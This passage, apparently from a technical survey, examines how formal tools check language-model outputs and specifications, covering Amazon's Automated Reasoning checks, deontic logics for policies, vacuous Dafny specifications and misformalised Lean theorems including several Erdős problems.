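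The corrected plan may still fail in the building. If the robot has only one gripper, it cannot pick up the parcel while holding the key. The validator can detect this problem only if the action model includes the gripper. Taking the key would then delete the fact "gripper empty", and the validator would reject the last step. Checking a plan takes just one pass through its steps, so the main difficulty is writing an adequate action model.

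### Ontologies, graph shapes and dictionaries

An *ontology* is a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. It can declare, for example, that nobody is both an employee and a contractor, and a reasoner can then reject a graph that puts E-2041 in both classes. Ontology reasoners are less suited to finding omissions. OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, makes an *open-world assumption*, which treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false. If the ontology requires every claim to have an approver and a claim names none, the reasoner infers that an unnamed approver exists. If the ontology allows at most one approver and the claim names two, the reasoner concludes that both names belong to the same person, unless the graph states that they are different people.

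A graph-shape language such as SHACL treats the graph as complete when checking it. The same two rules, written as shapes, would report the missing approver and the extra one. Omissions and surplus links in a language model's output are usually errors, so shapes are normally the better choice. An ontology can still help by deriving facts for the shapes to test.

Engineers use a *metamodel* for a similar purpose. It defines the types of element in a design and the permitted links between them. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AUTOSAR, a standard for car software. The task is to trigger an existing piece of software every 10 milliseconds. An event without a name breaks a structural rule, and an event that points to non-existent software breaks a reference rule. An event that fires every 20 milliseconds satisfies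 both kinds of rule but not the task. Deleting a faulty event would remove the violation but also the behaviour the engineer asked for, so the system rechecks the original task after every repair. In a test on railway models, 23 of 72 runs met the strictest criterion at first, and 51 did after repairs.

A checker can also draw its knowledge from a dictionary. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) asked models to assign each word in an Old English text to its dictionary headword. A validator looked up every answer in a lexicon based on the standard Old English dictionary, filtered by part of speech. It accepted exact matches and certain spelling variants. Otherwise, it could correct the spelling or send the model up to 30 similar headwords for another attempt.

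The validator improved accuracy in all 13 runs, by a median of 6.54 percentage points. Across 36,998 predictions it intervened 3,418 times, correcting 2,715 wrong answers and making 220 right ones wrong. Some of these new errors may occur because the lexicon lacks headwords that the reference labels use, such as *mann*.

The lookup checks that a headword exists and has the right part of speech, but not that it suits the sentence. The form *fet*, meaning "feet", belongs under *fot*. If a model assigns it to *fæt*, "vessel", the answer passes because *fæt* is also a real noun. Tichý and colleagues found this mistake three times in the human-made reference labels, where a model's correct answer would have been scored as wrong. To catch the error, a checker would need a rule about context, such as which verbs go with feet and which with vessels, and nobody has written such rules for most of the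 language.

### Programs

The rules for program code already exist in the language's *semantics*, which defines what each instruction does. Running a program applies these rules to one input at a time, so tests reveal errors only on the inputs someone tries. A program verifier can prove a property for all inputs, but many everyday languages have no mature verifier.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a way around this. The workflow translates the program into a language that has a verifier, and turns the developer's informal statement of the property into a formal one. It also writes formal contracts for the libraries the program calls, based on their documentation. The verifier then checks the translation. According to the paper, this is not an end-to-end proof about the original program, because the translations, the description of the libraries and the semantics of the source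 language do not all have formal backing.

Integer division, for example, rounds differently in Java and Python. In Java, −7 / 2 gives −3 because the language rounds towards zero, while Python's −7 // 2 gives −4 because it rounds down. A translator that treats the two as equivalent could produce a correct proof about a program that behaves differently from the one the company runs.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

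Company policies rarely come with a formal semantics, so someone has to translate them into logic. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this for companies whose chatbots answer questions about refunds, benefits and similar rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

The first stage happens once for each policy. The system splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and logical rules. The system then merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. The company's experts can inspect the rules, in logic or in structured English, and test them on examples.

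The second stage runs for every answer. Language models translate the question and answer into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*, using the policy's variables. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic formulas can all be true together, then checks them against the policy *M*. If *M*, *P* and the denial of *C* cannot all be true, the conclusion follows and the verdict is "Valid". If *M*, *P* and *C* cannot all be true, the verdict is "Invalid". If the conclusion is possible but does not follow, the verdict is "Satisfiable", and if the premises contradict the policy, it is "Impossible".

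In one of their examples, a park charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value and come in blocks of five, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no.

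The chatbot is right if the visitor uses no credits. The discount lowers the low-season price from $37.50 to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50 and the tax brings it to $35.75. With credits, the smaller discount and the fee make the admission $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total of $32.125 comes to $35.34 after tax, which is within the budget. The verdict is therefore "Satisfiable", and the solver returns both cases as evidence. An and colleagues asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the same answer, and both approved it.

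A "Valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student writing, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may approve this if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service also only reports its findings, so the company using it has to decide whether to block, rewrite or send the answer.

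### What the 99% figure measures

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The 99% figure in the technical paper measures something narrower, *soundness*, which An and colleagues define as one minus the fraction of all decisions that are wrong approvals. This is a measured rate, unlike the soundness of a checking program defined earlier, which is a guarantee relative to a specification.

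They tested 563 question-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions. Of these, 1,131 concerned correct answers and 558 concerned answers that the system should not have approved. They compared the service with language models that judged the answers directly:

| Method | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three translations must agree | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
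| Amazon's checker, without repeated translation | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three model judges must agree | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| One model judge with extended thinking | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 67.0% |

The checker that exceeded 99% soundness approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers. A program that approved nothing would score 100% for soundness and 33% for accuracy. Soundness is also calculated over all decisions, including those on correct answers, where a wrong approval is impossible. The checker approved 10 of the 558 answers that it should have refused, which is 1.8% of those answers and 5.6% of its 179 approvals.

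An and colleagues defend this measure on the grounds that an operator with thousands of conversations a day wants to know what share of all requests will receive a wrong approval, and that a refused answer can be revised or sent to staff. This is reasonable where a wrong approval does serious harm and staff can handle the refused answers. But at these rates, about 85 of every 100 correct answers would need revision or staff review.

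Most of the advantage over the model judges came from requiring three translations to agree. Without that requirement, the checker performed about as well as the three judges. Adding it reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. The solver's logic is exact either way, so translation and the quality of the formal policy seem to limit the results more than the reasoning does.

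These tests used policies that no person had reviewed. In a smaller case study of Ryanair's refund rules, several hours of expert revision cut wrong approvals from two to zero and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44. The reviewers had seen about two thirds of the test items during the revision, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. An and colleagues acknowledge that they made most of the main benchmark's bad answers by mechanically removing or reversing conditions, and that a real chatbot may make different mistakes.

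### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

The Ryanair study also shows why norms are harder to formalise than prices. The policy first denies a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later passage grants one to passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned these into two rules without exceptions:

flight operated ∧ did not travel → no refund

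denied boarding → refund

The rules require both a refund and no refund for a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, so the checker returned "Impossible" for a correct answer. Adding "and was not denied boarding" to the first rule fixes this, but a policy with many scattered exceptions needs many such additions. *Defeasible* logics handle exceptions directly by letting a more specific rule override a general one. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) counts this ability among the most basic requirements for formalising law.

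*Deontic logic* adds symbols for what ought to be the case. O*A* means that *A* is obligatory, and P*A* that it is permitted. In Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known system, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and obligations cannot conflict, so O*A* and O¬*A* are never both true. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) describes two places where this logic departs from ordinary judgement. It derives "You must post the letter or burn it" from "You must post the letter", but does not derive "You may eat an apple" from "You may eat an apple or a banana". A checker built on this logic could therefore reject a chatbot's correct statement that staff may take a taxi, when the policy permits a taxi or a hire car.

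The choice of logic matters most when someone has already broken a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses a promise to help a friend on Friday, where you will also see the friend on Saturday. Let *k* mean that you keep the promise and *a* that you apologise on Saturday. In Standard Deontic Logic, the situation might look like this:

1. O*k*: you ought to keep the promise.
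2. O(*k* → ¬*a*): it ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise.
3. ¬*k* → O*a*: if you do not keep it, you ought to apologise.
4. ¬*k*: you do not keep it.

Lines 1 and 2 together yield O¬*a*, and lines 3 and 4 yield O*a*. The logic forbids having both, so the four sentences contradict each other even though they seem compatible. Suppose a language model writes a plan for Saturday that includes an apology, and a checker has to decide whether the apology is a duty. A classical prover can derive anything from a contradiction, so it could certify the apology as both required and forbidden.

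Other logics write the conditional duty to apologise if a promise is broken as O(*a*/¬*k*). Åqvist's system E, which *Designing Normative Theories* explains in detail, ranks possible worlds by how good they are. O(*a*/¬*k*) is true when the best worlds with a broken promise all contain an apology. The best worlds overall contain a kept promise and no apology. The two duties concern different sets of worlds, so they do not conflict. Carmo and Jones's logic also distinguishes what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen now that the breach is settled.

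| Logic | What follows from the example | Is the apology a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Deontic Logic | A contradiction | Yes and no |
| System E | A duty to apologise given the breach, but an unconditional duty not to | Depends on which formula the checker tests |
| Carmo and Jones | An ideal duty to keep the promise and not apologise, and an actual duty to apologise | Yes |

The last verdict seems right, but the logic behind it is open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the two duties may apply at different times. *Designing Normative Theories* treats the search for the most suitable deontic logic as unfinished and argues that users should be able to choose. Its framework, LogiKEy, translates many logics into one more expressive logic, so the same theorem prover can run them all. This makes verdicts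 easy to compare, but someone still has to decide which logic matches the institution's norms.

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) used LogiKEy to measure the effect of that choice. They wrote 103 cases, many of them from medical ethics, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation connecting the two. A language model translated a case into one of four logics: ordinary first-order logic, KD (another name for Standard Deontic Logic), system E, or Carmo and Jones's logic. A theorem prover then tried to derive the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model could revise the explanation up to three times.

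The best combination, GPT-4o with KD, reached a proof in 77.67% of cases. First-order logic did worst overall with both models tested, although it produced fewer syntax errors and did best on common-sense reasoning. Both models are now old, so the comparison between logics is more useful than the absolute scores.

In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The premises are that autonomy must be respected and that wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat the patient. Of the four logics, only Carmo and Jones's led to a proof. In the other three, the translation treated "is a reason for" as a label with no logical connection to what you ought to do. With Carmo and Jones's logic, the model expressed each reason as a conditional obligation, then added a sentence saying that the duty to provide life-saving treatment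 takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

The model supplied the added sentence, which settles the ethical question. The prover confirmed only that the conclusion follows once that sentence is in place. Farjami and colleagues say they are studying the structure of such reasoning and make no claim about the right decision. Their success rate counts proofs found, so it does not penalise a logic or a model for proving a conclusion that should not follow. It supports their claim that the choice of logic affects what a checker can prove, but it does not show which logic gives the most accurate verdicts.

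### Translating text into formal facts

Structured outputs avoid some of this difficulty, because a plan or a program is already in symbols. But an answer in English must first be translated, and so must the hotel bill that the model turned into a record. If a language model does the translation, part of the judgement remains with a model. Suppose a policy grants leave for the funeral of an "immediate family member", and a chatbot tells an employee that the death of a former stepfather qualifies. If a model sets the variable "immediate family" to true, the solver will approve the answer. The model will have decided the only disputed question, whether a former stepfather counts, before the solver runs.

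One reply is to give the model a narrower task. In *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026), the model only estimates how likely each of a list of facts is to hold in a conversation, and a logic program works out what the policy implies. On a safety benchmark, the system complied with 0.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 6.0% when a model judged the policy directly and 22.0% with no guard. *PolicyGuard* (2026) applies the idea to contracts, using small questions about the evidence in the text and a formal rule that combines the answers. This works well for questions such as whether a contract sets a notice period of 30 days. If the contract requires "reasonable notice", someone first has to replace the phrase with exact conditions, and that person decides what counts as reasonable.

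Narrowing can also leave the model without the terms it needs. *VeriCoT* (2025), which checks a model's reasoning step by step, first tries to translate each step using only the existing vocabulary. If that fails, a model adds new terms and the system tries again, up to three times, before marking the step as untranslatable. This is safer than forcing the step into the nearest available variable, but the checker then covers less. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) found missing vocabulary to be the main obstacle in formalising driving law.

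A company can also translate the same text more than once, as Amazon does. NeuroSTAR has several generators translate the same sentence into a logic of events over time. It converts the results into automata, simple machines that accept or reject sequences of events, and uses the differences between them to guide the generators towards a common formula. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two benchmarks after its developers removed 48.43% of the original data for ambiguity or inconsistency. Real policies also contain ambiguous or inconsistent sentences, which a company cannot simply delete.

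The comparison has to cover the formulas as well as the final verdicts. If one model translates "at most €40" as "less than €40", its translation will give the same verdict as a correct one on a €62 dinner and a €20 lunch, and a different verdict only on a bill of exactly €40. *LEANGUARD* cites work on detecting wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Amazon's system uses a solver to compare the formulas, which would detect this difference but cannot detect a mistake that all the models share. In Amazon's main test, ten wrong answers passed even though all three translations agreed, but some of those errors may have come from the unreviewed policies.

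People can also audit the translation. VeriCoT records which words in the text correspond to which part of the formula, and *PolicyGuard* lets legal experts inspect and edit each question and rule separately. An auditor can then see that the model set "immediate family" to true for a former stepfather, and disagree. If a model judge returns only a verdict, the auditor has no such step to correct. But auditing every answer would take much of the labour that the checker was supposed to save, so companies are more likely to audit the policy once and sample the answers.

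In some tasks the system can limit the damage from a bad translation. *Prove What You Can* (2026) checks individual steps of an argument and reuses only those that pass, so it does not need a correct formal version of the whole problem. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) looks for a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time a program repeats a loop. One model explains why a proposed invariant should work, and another translates the explanation into logic so that a solver can find the faulty step. A mistranslation can send the search in the wrong direction, but the paper argues that it affects only efficiency, not soundness. This is possible because a verifier can test the invariant against the program, which is itself a formal object. The funeral-leave answer cannot be checked this way, because the meaning of "immediate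 family" exists only in the policy's prose and in the minds of the people who apply it.

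## Testing whether the specification captures the requirement

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and a language model writes this program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which limits the inputs to lists with at least one number. The program ignores the list and returns 0, although the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. Whether Dafny accepts the program depends on the *postcondition*, which sets out what must be true of the result:

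| Postcondition | What Dafny has to prove | Dafny's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program is well formed and finishes | Accepts |
| `result >= 0` | 0 is at least 0 | Accepts |
| `result in nums` and `forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result` | 0 is in every non-empty list, and no number in the list exceeds it | Rejects |

Only the last postcondition is adequate, and it needs both parts. If it required only that the result be in the list, a program could return 5 for [5, 3, 7]. If it required only that no number exceed the result, a program could return 1,000. The condition `result >= 0` is too weak and also too strict. With that condition, Dafny would reject a correct program, because the largest number in [−2, −5] is negative.

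Dafny's verdicts are correct in all of these cases, and a better verifier would give the same ones. Finding the fault requires testing the specification itself.

### Verified programs with almost no specification

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval can leave out. They reran a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it and Dafny translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at every problem in three collections of short programming tasks. They then reported the results at three levels, the last two as shares of the programs that the verifier accepted:

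| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1: the verifier accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2: the program has a postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Level 3: a postcondition refers to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For Level 3, a postcondition must use a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file. A short program can check this in under 10 milliseconds by comparing names.

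The prompt probably explains much of the gap. Its worked example has no postcondition, only a few test cases whose expected results Dafny assumes instead of proving, and the model copied this pattern. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude can write specifications. Most of the programs were also right, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the basic tests, but the 99.1% figure adds little to that evidence.

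Vempaty and colleagues warn that a specification can be meaningful even if it doesn't refer to a named predicate. For example, the postcondition `result == 2 * x` fully describes a doubling function but fails Level 3, which requires a named predicate. A postcondition could also pass Level 3 by using a named predicate that is always true. The 1.9% figure is therefore not the share of programs with a meaningful specification. A firmer conclusion, from Level 2, is that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition for the verifier to prove.

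In a second experiment, they wrote Rust programs with their own system, which refuses any component that fails Level 3. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On another, VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. These failures could come from a specification that misses part of the requirement, a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust, or a wrong expected answer in the tests. The study does not separate these causes.

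The remaining 1,316 VeriContest samples passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed a stricter set of checks, which included running the postcondition on right and wrong answers. Since the programs had already passed, most of the failures presumably came from inadequate preconditions or postconditions, such as a postcondition that would also accept a wrong answer.

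### Five tests and what each misses

A program can run several tests on a specification without interpreting the prose. For the largest-number function, each test catches some faulty postconditions and misses others:

| Test | Faulty postcondition it catches | Faulty postcondition it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability: can any output pass? | The result is in the list and exceeds every number in it | The result is at least 0 |
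| Vacuity: does any output fail? | None at all | The result is at least 0 |
| Mutation: does the verifier accept a program altered to return the smallest number? | The result is in the list | No number in the list exceeds the result |
| Examples: for [5, 3, 7], does it accept 7 and reject 0, 3 and 5? | The result is at least 0 | The result is the last number |
| Known consequences: is there exactly one right answer, whatever the order of the list? | The result is the last number | The result is the smallest number |

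*Satisfiability* matters because a verifier will prove any claim about inputs that cannot exist. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a theorem about the smallest period of a sequence. Its hypotheses required that no number below *N* be a period, but the formal definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence. No positive *N* could meet the hypotheses, so a prover could derive the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics. A satisfiability test can expose this mistake, but not a specification that is too weak.

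A *vacuity* test checks whether a specification rules anything out. The specification `result >= 0` passes because it rules out −1. A stricter version of the test submits a program that always returns a constant, such as 0, and would catch this case because `result >= 0` accepts that program.

*Mutation* makes small changes to a correct program, such as swapping "less than" for "greater than". If the changed program behaves differently and the verifier still accepts it, the specification is too weak. The method requires a correct program that the verifier already accepts, and it explores only mistakes close to that program, so swapping a comparison would not produce a version that returns 1,000.

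*Positive and negative examples* test the postcondition directly. Vempaty and colleagues ran a check of this kind, called Post2Exe, on VeriContest. It compiles the postcondition into a program that returns true or false, then runs that program on right and wrong answers. It can miss any fault that appears only on inputs missing from the examples. Adding the example [7, 3, 5] would expose the postcondition that requires the last number.

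One way to test a specification is to prove its *known consequences*, the facts that should follow if it is correct. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a repository of 7,559 mathematical statements in the proof assistant Lean, including 2,144 such tests, about 98% of which have proofs. One definition in the repository, of polynomials with odd coefficients, mistakenly required every coefficient to be odd, including those above the polynomial's degree, which are all zero, so no polynomial could satisfy it. A contributor who tried to prove that *x* + 1 satisfies the definition would have found the problem at once.

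For a mathematical problem with a known solution, the best test of the formal statement may be to formalise the solution too. The guide *IMO Lean formalization conventions* warns of a high risk of mistakes in statements that nobody has validated this way. An open problem has no known solution to formalise, so only weaker tests of its statement are available.

### How well models write specifications

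In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in the proof assistant Rocq. A model had to prove that each specification accepted a set of correct input-output pairs, which averaged 756 per problem. The researchers also altered the reference programs to produce ten wrong outputs per problem, which the specification should reject.

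The best generator, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the problems and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22%. Yang and colleagues also tested specifications that experts had written and reviewed. The same prover, again Gemini, could show that these accepted all the correct pairs in only 30.49% of cases. The best model therefore came close to the experts, and the prover probably accounts for much of the failure in both cases. Invalid Rocq was another large obstacle, since even Gemini's specifications compiled only 78.05% of the time.

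For all six models, every specification that passed the positive examples also passed the negative ones. Yang and colleagues infer that a specification that passes so many positive examples is usually precise. This is hard to confirm because the prover tried to show that a specification accepted a wrong output only if a language model had first judged that it did. An error by that judge could therefore hide a specification that was too permissive. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher at both writing specifications and proving.

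When a proof fails, the specification may be wrong or the prover may be too weak, a problem Yang and colleagues call *evaluation duality*. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* gives a clearer case of a weak proof. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to add the specifications a verifier needed to check 303 C functions. Only 31.4% of the functions verified, even though the models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of preconditions and postconditions. Some of the inputs already contained these conditions in formal language.

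VeriFast, the verifier in that study, needs instructions about how a program uses memory as well as a statement of what the program should do. To verify a function that appends an item to a linked list, a programmer must add 34 lines of these instructions to 16 lines of code. Fan and colleagues repaired 50 failed functions by hand and traced 94% of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of verifier. A company that rewrote its requirement after every failed proof would therefore usually leave the actual error uncorrected.

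In other cases the statement itself is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised part of statistical learning theory in Lean, found three false target statements that had passed several rounds of review by the AI that wrote them. One bounded the area under a curve by a rectangle, which works if the curve only rises or only falls, but this curve did neither. The AI kept failing to prove the statements and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proofs. People found the errors by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking the statement whenever a proof keeps failing, and having a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

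Proving the negation of a statement is much better evidence of an error than failing to prove the statement. If a prover disproves a supposedly true theorem, either the original mathematics or the formal statement must contain an error, regardless of how strong the prover is.

### Theorem statements that compile but are wrong

When Lean compiles a theorem statement, it checks that the statement is well-typed, but not that it expresses the intended theorem. Lean's conventions make some mistakes easy to overlook. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean.

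Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five widely used collections of Lean problems for such faults. Their programs produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate of a fault. These figures count several versions of the same collections separately. Half of the certified faults were in a single collection, where a prover could cite the theorem it was meant to prove because the file had declared it as an axiom. For another 79, the certificate was a counterexample to the theorem.

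Faulty statements distort test scores in both directions. The researchers corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two provers had scored zero on these problems because the statements were unprovable. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is too weak raises the score, because the prover gets credit for proving an easier theorem.

Several well-documented cases come from the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, which are collected on a public website. Problem 1054 defines a function *f* and asks, in effect, whether *f*(*n*)/*n* grows without bound. *Formal Conjectures* records that a misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside the limit. Lean therefore took the limit of the true-or-false statements "*f*(*n*)/*n* is infinite" instead of the limit of the ratios. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the formal version of Problem 480 required *m*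 ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

Problem 124 attracted attention in 2025, when an AI prover called Aristotle solved it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the proof was easy because the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different flaw, an unintended extra hypothesis in the formal version, and notes that Aristotle's proof did not use it. Neither flaw invalidates the proof, but the first means that it settled an easier question than Erdős had in mind.

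In Problem 728, the fault was in the prose. The problem concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that

*a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!,

where *a* and *b* both exceed ε*n* for a small number ε, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than *C* log *n*. The source gave no upper limit on *a* + *b*. Anyone can therefore choose *b* = *n* and a large *a*, which makes the two sides equal. The corrected version also requires *a* + *b* to be less than *n* + *C*′ log *n*. For large *n* this rules out the trick, because *a* would have to be greater than ε*n* but less than *C*′ log *n*.

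*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI system first proved one reading of the vague problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that one. Participants in the website's forum then agreed on the intended version, and AI systems extended the proof to cover it in January 2026. Even a perfect translation of the original prose would have formalised the wrong problem.

Such source errors are rare in the repository's records. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalised statements. In about 87% of them, the prose was accurate but the translation was wrong. In most of the rest, the prose left out a convention that experts take for granted. An audit of 100 statements from one fixed test set found 14 that were unfaithful, a figure the paper treats as a minimum. Seven of those were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable and three were weaker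 than intended.

The project now regularly runs AI provers on the repository, asking them to prove or disprove each statement. A surprisingly short proof of a famous conjecture usually means that somebody formalized the conjecture incorrectly. This test catches more errors as provers improve, but a slightly wrong statement can be as hard to settle as the correct one, and the provers may then not reveal the error.

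### Measuring how faithfully models formalise mathematics

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The strongest system, an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read the compiler's errors, produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but translations of only 57.7% of the statements were accepted. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

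Across different sets of tools, giving the agent access to the compiler's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points. Nearly half of that gain, 22.1 points, came from translations that failed the test for faithfulness. The agent revised each statement until Lean accepted it, and changing a statement's meaning can make it compile.

Two newer models did much better without any tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each. Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 rejections. The review attributed only four to translation errors and the rest to the judge, defects in the textbook statements, or both. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rate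 is uncertain. However, Lean proved the two translations equivalent in nine pairs that the judge had graded differently.

Simple arithmetic explains why a judge's objections become less useful as translators improve. Let *e* be the share of translations that are unfaithful, *f* the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and *m* the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

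*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If the translator is wrong 30% of the time, 79% of the rejected translations are actually wrong. If the translator is wrong 1% of the time, only 8% are, because faithful translations then far outnumber wrong ones, even though the judge's error rates are the same.

A judge that has read the requirement may be biased toward finding it in the specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that avoids this. One model translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, a function should remove the front item of a list, but its specification describes a list without its last item. A reader who expects the specification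 to be correct could miss the wrong index because the specification otherwise looks right. In the back-translation, the function drops the last item, which makes the contradiction easy to see.

Amster and colleagues tested how well tools judge whether a specification captures its requirement, using 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The Dafny pairs included 182 with deliberate mismatches, and Dafny verified the programs in all of them. About a third of all the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so that a tool could not score well by rejecting anything that looked edited. The score was the average of the percentage of faithful pairs the tool accepted and the percentage of unfaithful pairs it rejected. A single model shown both the requirement and the specification scored 80% to 84%, depending on the language, and claimcheck scored 88% to 93%.

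Part of that gain came from giving claimcheck a list of harmless rewrites, and a single model with the same list scored 83% to 89%. On Lean, claimcheck still accepted about 12% of the unfaithful statements. Claimcheck's advantage shrank with stronger judges, in a version that also showed them the specification. Most of the errors in the benchmark came from mechanical edits, and models' own mistakes may be harder to spot.

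Locating an error appears harder than detecting one. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) asked eight models to match each phrase of a mathematical statement with its formal counterpart and mark the mismatches. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 47.8% on a score that combines the share of defects it found with the share of its reports that were correct. When a statement had two or more defects, GPT-6 Astra found all of them only 4.5% of the time.

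A translator can also be unfaithful by correcting errors in the original. *FaithformBench* (2026) made valid mathematical statements invalid and checked whether the formal versions were invalid too. Its results suggest that one specialised model, Goedel, often corrected the errors without reporting them. This would undermine checks of a language model's reasoning, because the prover would accept a corrected argument while the user relied on the faulty one.

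### Why no algorithm can settle fidelity

Let *S*(*x*, *y*) mean that the specification accepts output *y* for input *x*, and let *R*(*x*, *y*) mean that the output meets the requirement as its author intends it. The specification is faithful if

*S*(*x*, *y*) ⇔ *R*(*x*, *y*) for every *x* and *y*.

An algorithm can work with the specification *S* because it is a formula, but the requirement *R*, like the meaning of "immediate family" in the leave policy, is not written as one. A model can translate the prose into a second formula, and a solver can compare that with *S*, just as it can compare specifications that two people wrote independently. But the second formula may also misrepresent *R*, and checking it raises the same problem.

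Even for two formal statements, no algorithm can always decide whether they are equivalent. Such an algorithm could determine whether any statement of arithmetic is true by comparing it with 0 = 0, and results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 rule this out. Provers can still settle many individual cases. Zhang and colleagues ran a limited proof search on 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same statements and proved 113 of the pairs equivalent. The search found no proof for the other 70, but those pairs may still be equivalent.

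A single pair (*x*, *y*) on which *S* and *R* disagree is a counterexample. For a simple specification, a program can evaluate *S* on that pair, and a person can often judge *R* without being able to read the formula. Anyone who knows what "largest" means can see that 0 is wrong for [5, 3, 7]. A manager who has never seen the expense checker's code can refuse two €31 dinners on the same day, and since the checker approves both, its specification does not match the policy.

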